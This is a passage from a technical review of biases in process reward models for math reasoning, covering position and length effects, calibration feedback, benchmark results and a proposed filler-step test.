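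Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest three explanations: the model's uncertainty accumulates as the context grows, it confuses the soundness of a step with the correctness of the final answer, and later steps are longer. The restatements fit the second explanation best. A typical late restatement is "Thus the answer is 42", and a rater that judges the answer wrong would reject that step. But the sorting of steps into types is unreliable for restatements. When another language model, GLM-5.2, sorted 200 of the steps again, its labels matched the originals for over 90% of the computations but only 27% of the restatements and 12% of the verification steps.

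Another possibility is that rejections carry over. If a rater wrongly rejects one step and then rejects whatever builds on it, its acceptance rate falls along the solution even if it makes new errors at a constant rate. The one solution that Murugaboopathy and colleagues print doesn't follow this pattern. In it, GPT-5-mini rejects a correct computation at step 8 but accepts steps 9 and 15. Counting how often the model accepts steps after its own first rejection would be a better test.

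The trend also depends on the rater. In a shared sample of 1,000 steps, the correlation between relative position and rating error was −0.25 for GPT-5-mini and −0.12 for GLM-5.2 with a grading prompt.

### Long steps

The overlap between long steps and late ones can explain only part of the position effect. GPT-5-mini underrated steps of more than 200 characters by about 30 points, but only 18,008 steps, or 3%, are this long. Even if all of them were in the last fifth, they would make up 37% of it, and based on the typical shortfall for each length, step length would account for about 16 points of the 32-point shortfall there. Position could explain the whole length effect if nearly all the long steps were in the last fifth. Murugaboopathy and colleagues don't break the ratings down by length and position together.

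This length effect is the opposite of the one in CoLD, where trained PRMs gave higher scores to the longer of two wordings. This may be because CoLD rewrites a single step, while *LUCID* compares different steps, and a naturally long step usually makes more claims. However, the experts called 92.1% of the steps between 200 and 500 characters sound, slightly more than average, even though more claims should mean more mistakes.

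The effect of step length may also depend on the kind of model. A language model told to look for flaws flags more of them in a longer step, whereas a PRM trained mostly on positive labels may accept any step that looks fluent.

Scores may rise with step length up to a point and then fall, which would agree with both studies and fit the figures better than either of the other explanations. GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate rose from 80.3% for steps under 50 characters to 85.0% for those between 50 and 100, while the experts' rate rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. The sharp drop came only above 200 characters. CoLD's rewriter expanded steps slightly, so many of its changes probably stayed in the lower range. Running the CoLD rewriting test on GPT-5-mini would show whether its scores follow this pattern.

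### Telling the rater about its errors

Murugaboopathy and colleagues used their diagnosis to correct the rating model without retraining it. A program compares the model's ratings with expert labels for a sample of steps. It computes the gap between their acceptance rates, overall and for each step type, and the correlation between a step's position and the model's error. A short text with these figures then goes into the prompt the model uses to grade new steps. The text states, for example, that the model accepts 83.1% of steps although 91.3% are sound, and that it underrates later steps. The method skips models whose gap is small or uncertain, and it discards the new ratings if the gap hasn't shrunk.

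The table shows the effect on 1,000 new steps, of which 84 were unsound.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the model's and the experts' acceptance rates | 7.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Accuracy | 79.0% | 85.7% |
| Sound steps rejected | 144 | 76 |
| Unsound steps caught | 18 | 17 |

The feedback improved the model's calibration, but the model caught no more mistakes. Accuracy rose because the model rejected fewer sound steps, but it stayed below the 91.6% that accepting every step would give. On a balanced sample of 84 sound and 84 unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. Murugaboopathy and colleagues conclude that the feedback shifts the model's threshold without helping it tell sound steps from unsound ones.

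The balanced sample is too small to prove this, since its figures imply that the model rejected only six sound steps before the feedback and three after. The re-grading was at least selective, because when the team overturned rejections at random until the rates matched, only five or six of the 84 unsound steps were still caught. This selectivity is compatible with a moved threshold, since a more lenient rater would drop its least confident rejections first.

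The feedback left late steps underrated, though it reduced the shortfall from 18.4 to about 8.5 points on 1,000 steps from the second half of solutions. Feedback based only on early steps did almost as well, leaving a shortfall of 8.8 points. In the main test, a message about only the overall gap raised accuracy by 6.3 points, while one about only position raised it by 2.3. The feedback thus seems to work as a general instruction to be more lenient. General leniency cannot fully correct a gap that grows along the solution, because enough leniency to fix the ratings of late steps would make those of early steps too generous.

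### How much position and length predict

In the same study, Murugaboopathy and colleagues tested how well position and length predict the experts' labels. They trained small classifiers on each step's type, relative position and length, and on the difficulty of the problem. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifiers classified every step as sound, including the unsound ones. Difficulty contributed nothing because PRM800K doesn't record it and the team gave every problem the same value.

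This result shows less than it seems to. About 8% of the steps are unsound, and a classifier would reject a step only if its features raised that risk above 50%. Even among the 30 steps longer than 1,000 characters, the experts called 80% sound. A feature could noticeably affect scores without ever pushing one below 0.5.

The experts' rates by position give a better idea of how much a model could gain from using position. The largest difference is between 89.7% and 92.3%, which corresponds to 0.32 in the logit difference, enough to raise a score of 0.5 to 0.58. For a model that predicts only the average rate, learning the five rates would lower the cross-entropy loss by about 0.3%. A model trained on these labels therefore gains very little from using relative position. It might still gain from the step index, which the study doesn't report, and the filtered labels may not match those that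 developers train on. But GPT-5-mini's late strictness cannot be copied from these labels, which have almost no such pattern.

The features were much more useful for correcting the ratings. The team trained a model on 1,000 expert labels to predict a step's soundness from GPT-5-mini's rating and the step's features. They then ranked candidate solutions to 7,348 problems by mean step score. The top-ranked solution had the right answer for 28.9% of problems, compared with 15.2% using the raw ratings and 27.5% using the expert labels. Some of this gain comes from breaking ties rather than correcting bias, because yes-or-no ratings leave many solutions tied and probabilities separate them. This is probably also why the corrected ratings did better than the expert labels.

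### Where discriminative PRMs miss mistakes

No comparable measurement seems to exist for discriminative PRMs. ProcessBench has expert labels, but Zheng and colleagues report accuracy by problem set, not by error position. Their task would also distort a breakdown by position, because it treats the first step a PRM rejects as the predicted location of the mistake. For example, a PRM with no position bias that accepts 95% of correct steps and rejects 50% of wrong ones would locate 47.5% of mistakes at step 2 but only 31.5% of those at step 10, because it would first have to accept nine correct steps instead of one.

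PRMBench avoids this problem by judging each step separately. Song and colleagues plotted the share of wrong steps each model detected at each step position. Trained PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's and ReasonEval-7B, detected a larger share at later steps, while the share for prompted proprietary models stayed about the same.

The plot covers only wrong steps, so a PRM that gives lower scores to all late steps would show the same rise as one that judges late steps better. The kind of mistake also varies with position. Confidently stated falsehoods first appear at step 11.4 on average, compared with step 4.9 for circular reasoning. On a measure that combines performance on correct and wrong steps, ReasonEval-7B scores 66.0 for confident falsehoods and 50.1 for circular reasoning, so its rise may partly reflect late mistakes that are easier to detect. That explanation doesn't work for Math-Shepherd's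 PRM, which scores slightly lower for confident falsehoods (47.7) than for circular reasoning (50.3).

In *Socratic-PRMBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the steps where models located mistakes with the steps where the mistakes actually were. The benchmark's 2,995 solutions, like those in PRMBench, contain mistakes written by GPT-4o. The positions predicted by a PRM from the Qwen team and by o3-mini, a prompted language model, were shifted towards later steps, while Math-Shepherd's PRM tended to reject steps too early. Li and colleagues interpret the later predictions as late detection and the early rejections as false alarms at the start of solutions.

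General strictness could produce both shifts. The Qwen PRM accepts 90.8% of correct steps, and the Math-Shepherd PRM accepts 73.3%. If these rates are the same at every position and errors are independent, the chance of wrongly rejecting at least one of the first four correct steps is 32% for the Qwen PRM and 71% for the Math-Shepherd PRM. A strict model's first rejection will therefore usually come too early. The Qwen PRM also rejects only 42.9% of wrong steps, so when a solution has several wrong steps, its first rejection will often come too late.

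The effect of a mistake's position is also hard to separate from the effect of its type. Mistakes in restating the problem first occur at step 1.5 on average, and mistakes in combining earlier results first occur at step 7.2. The Qwen PRM does much better on the second type, so it could miss early mistakes because of their type rather than their position.

*MPBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, shows that the effect of a mistake's position depends on the task. When models judged individual steps, their performance depended little on where the mistake was and sometimes improved at later steps. When they searched for the right path through a solution, performance generally fell as the mistake came later. A curve of accuracy by position therefore reflects both the model and its task, and separating the two requires results for correct and wrong steps at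 each position.

### Reading the solution backwards

A PRM normally scores early steps with little context and late steps with a lot. The bidirectional PRM of Zhang and colleagues was designed to give early steps the context they lack. It processes each solution twice, once in the usual order and once with the order of the steps reversed. In the reversed pass, the score of step *t* depends on the problem, step *t* and the steps after it, but not on the steps before it. The final score is

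r = g × r_forward + (1 − g) × r_backward

where *g* is a weight between 0 and 1. A small added network computes *g* separately for each step from the internal states of both passes. The design doubles the computation but adds only about 5% to the running time, because the two passes can run in parallel.

Zhang and colleagues trained forward and bidirectional versions on Math-Shepherd's completion-based labels and measured the average distance between step scores and labels along the solution. The forward pass had smaller errors near the end, and the backward pass between 10% and 30% of the way through. Both did worst around the middle, close to where mistakes begin on average (52%). The combined score had the smallest error throughout. The weight *g* rose steadily along the solution, so the combined score gave more weight to the backward pass for early steps and to the forward pass for late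 ones.

This is the most direct measurement of how the accuracy of discriminative PRMs changes with relative position, but it uses the absolute size of the error, which doesn't show whether scores at a given position are too high or too low. It also treats completion-based labels as the truth. In one printed solution, for example, the third step correctly sets the area of a circle divided by its circumference equal to 20. The step is labeled wrong and all three scores are 1.00, so the measurement counts the models' correct scores as the largest possible error.

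The bidirectional version also raised best-of-N accuracy. Averaged over policies, problem sets and training objectives, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.4% with the smallest base model, from 47.4% to 51.3% with the middle one and from 47.0% to 50.3% with the largest. On ProcessBench, the middle model's average F1 rose from 24.6 to 30.2. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an average relative gain of 37.7%, much of which comes from OlympiadBench, where F1 rose from 13.3 to 32.9. The ProcessBench gains are important because its labels come from experts. On completion-based labels, the backward pass might do well just by recognizing wrong answers, since it starts with the final answer.

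Combining any two models can improve accuracy, so the team also averaged pairs that read in the same direction. The table gives best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 for the middle base model, trained with cross-entropy.

| Policy | Forward | Backward | Two forward | Two backward | Both, plain average | Both, weighted by *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 32.8% | 32.3% | 34.6% | 34.0% | 38.2% | 38.6% |
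| MuggleMath-13B | 25.9% | 27.6% | 30.4% | 33.2% | 33.3% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 41.4% | 40.4% | 43.6% | 41.4% | 44.0% | 48.5% |

With the MetaMath policy, combining a forward and a backward model clearly beats using two models of the same direction. With MuggleMath, two backward models do about as well as one of each. With Llama, a plain average of the two directions gains almost nothing over two forward models, and the improvement comes from the weighting. Context from later steps seems to help, but how much depends on the policy.

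In the team's main example, the forward PRM already had the context it needed to reject a wrong step. A sequence starts at 1, and each term is twice the previous one plus 1. Step 1 correctly lists the terms 3, 7 and 15. Step 2 proposes the formula 2n − 1, which gives 5 where the list has 7, and step 4 uses false algebra to justify it. The forward model scores all five steps at 0.99 or above, while the backward pass gives step 2 a score of 0.29 and step 4 a score of 0.00. Some of the benefit of a backward pass may therefore come from reading the solution a second time in a different way, rather than from extra context.

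The backward pass can also miss errors. Later in the circle problem, step 4 loses a factor of 2 that was present in step 3. The backward pass cannot use step 3 when it scores step 4, and it gives the step 0.63. The forward pass gives it 0.01, and the combined score is 0.18.

Reading in both directions could help with the empty answers, such as "Thank you.", that Cheng and colleagues observed, but it could also introduce a new bias. Unlike a forward PRM, a bidirectional one can infer a step's relative position in the solution, and that position helps predict completion-based labels because they change along a solution.

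### Moving a step without changing it

All these measurements compare different steps at different positions. No published study seems to have scored the same step at several positions while keeping the rest of the reasoning fixed. Deleting a step, as Zheng did in *StrictPRMBench*, moves the later steps one position earlier but also removes something they may depend on. Zhang and colleagues merged steps, split steps and inserted noise in ProcessBench solutions. These edits lowered F1 by an average of 7.5% for the forward PRMs and 5.2% for the bidirectional ones, but the test combined all three kinds of edit, and Zhang and colleagues didn't report how individual scores changed.

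In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) edited 4,687 solutions and scored them again with five process reward models. One edit reordered the steps but kept each step after those it depends on. Another inserted steps that restate or check earlier work. Half of the original solutions contained a deliberate mistake in the middle.

Reordering affected Math-Shepherd's PRM most. The correlation between its solution scores and correctness fell by 0.152 from 0.381, and the score rose by more than 10% for 32.8% of the solutions. If reordering added only random noise, the correlation would become

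ρ′ = ρ × s / √(s² + e²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the original scores and *e* that of the noise. A fall from 0.381 to 0.229 requires noise 1.33 times as large as the original spread. That is a large effect for an edit that is supposed to leave the mathematics intact.

Some of the reordered solutions may have deserved different scores. In a check of 500 edited solutions, annotators judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid, compared with 3.6% of those with inserted steps. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid cases they found, but the unchecked solutions probably include others. Reordering also changes both a step's position and the text before it. The results cover only whole solutions, so they don't show which steps' scores rose or fell.

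Inserted steps had the largest effect on the Qwen team's PRM, raising the solution score by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases. Shihab and colleagues explain such increases for PRMs that average their step scores. Adding *m* steps to a solution of *k* steps changes the mean by

m/(k + m) × (average score of the inserted steps − average score of the original steps)

The formula assumes that the original steps keep their scores when new steps come before them. A test of position bias has to check this assumption.

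In such a test, researchers would insert one, two, four or eight harmless steps before a target step and score the target each time. The inserted steps could restate the given information or recall a true definition. A person would have to confirm that the target is still as correct as before. Moving the target instead could change its correct label. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of writing down the root of a quadratic equation before the simplifications that lead to it.

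Inserted steps add both text and step markers, so two controls would be needed to separate their effects.

| | No new markers | New markers |
|---|---|---|
| **No new text** | Original solution | Earlier steps split into smaller ones |
| **New text** | Filler added to an existing step | Filler added as separate steps |

The top row changes the target's index without changing any words, so it is the cleanest comparison. The left column changes the amount of text but not the index. Suppose the target's score falls from 0.90 to 0.80 when the filler forms separate steps, but only to 0.88 when the same filler is part of an existing step. The logit difference falls by 0.81 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, so about three quarters of the effect comes from the markers.

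The test would need both correct and wrong target steps. If the scores of both rise, the PRM has become more lenient at later positions. If the two sets of scores move closer together, the filler has made the PRM worse at judging the target step. Only a bidirectional PRM would also need a test with filler after the target, because later steps cannot change the score a forward PRM gives it.

This design would also be a fair test of PRMs trained on completion-based labels. Harmless filler brings the solution no closer to the answer, so an accurate forecast should barely change. If the score rises anyway, the PRM is treating a higher step index as a sign of progress.
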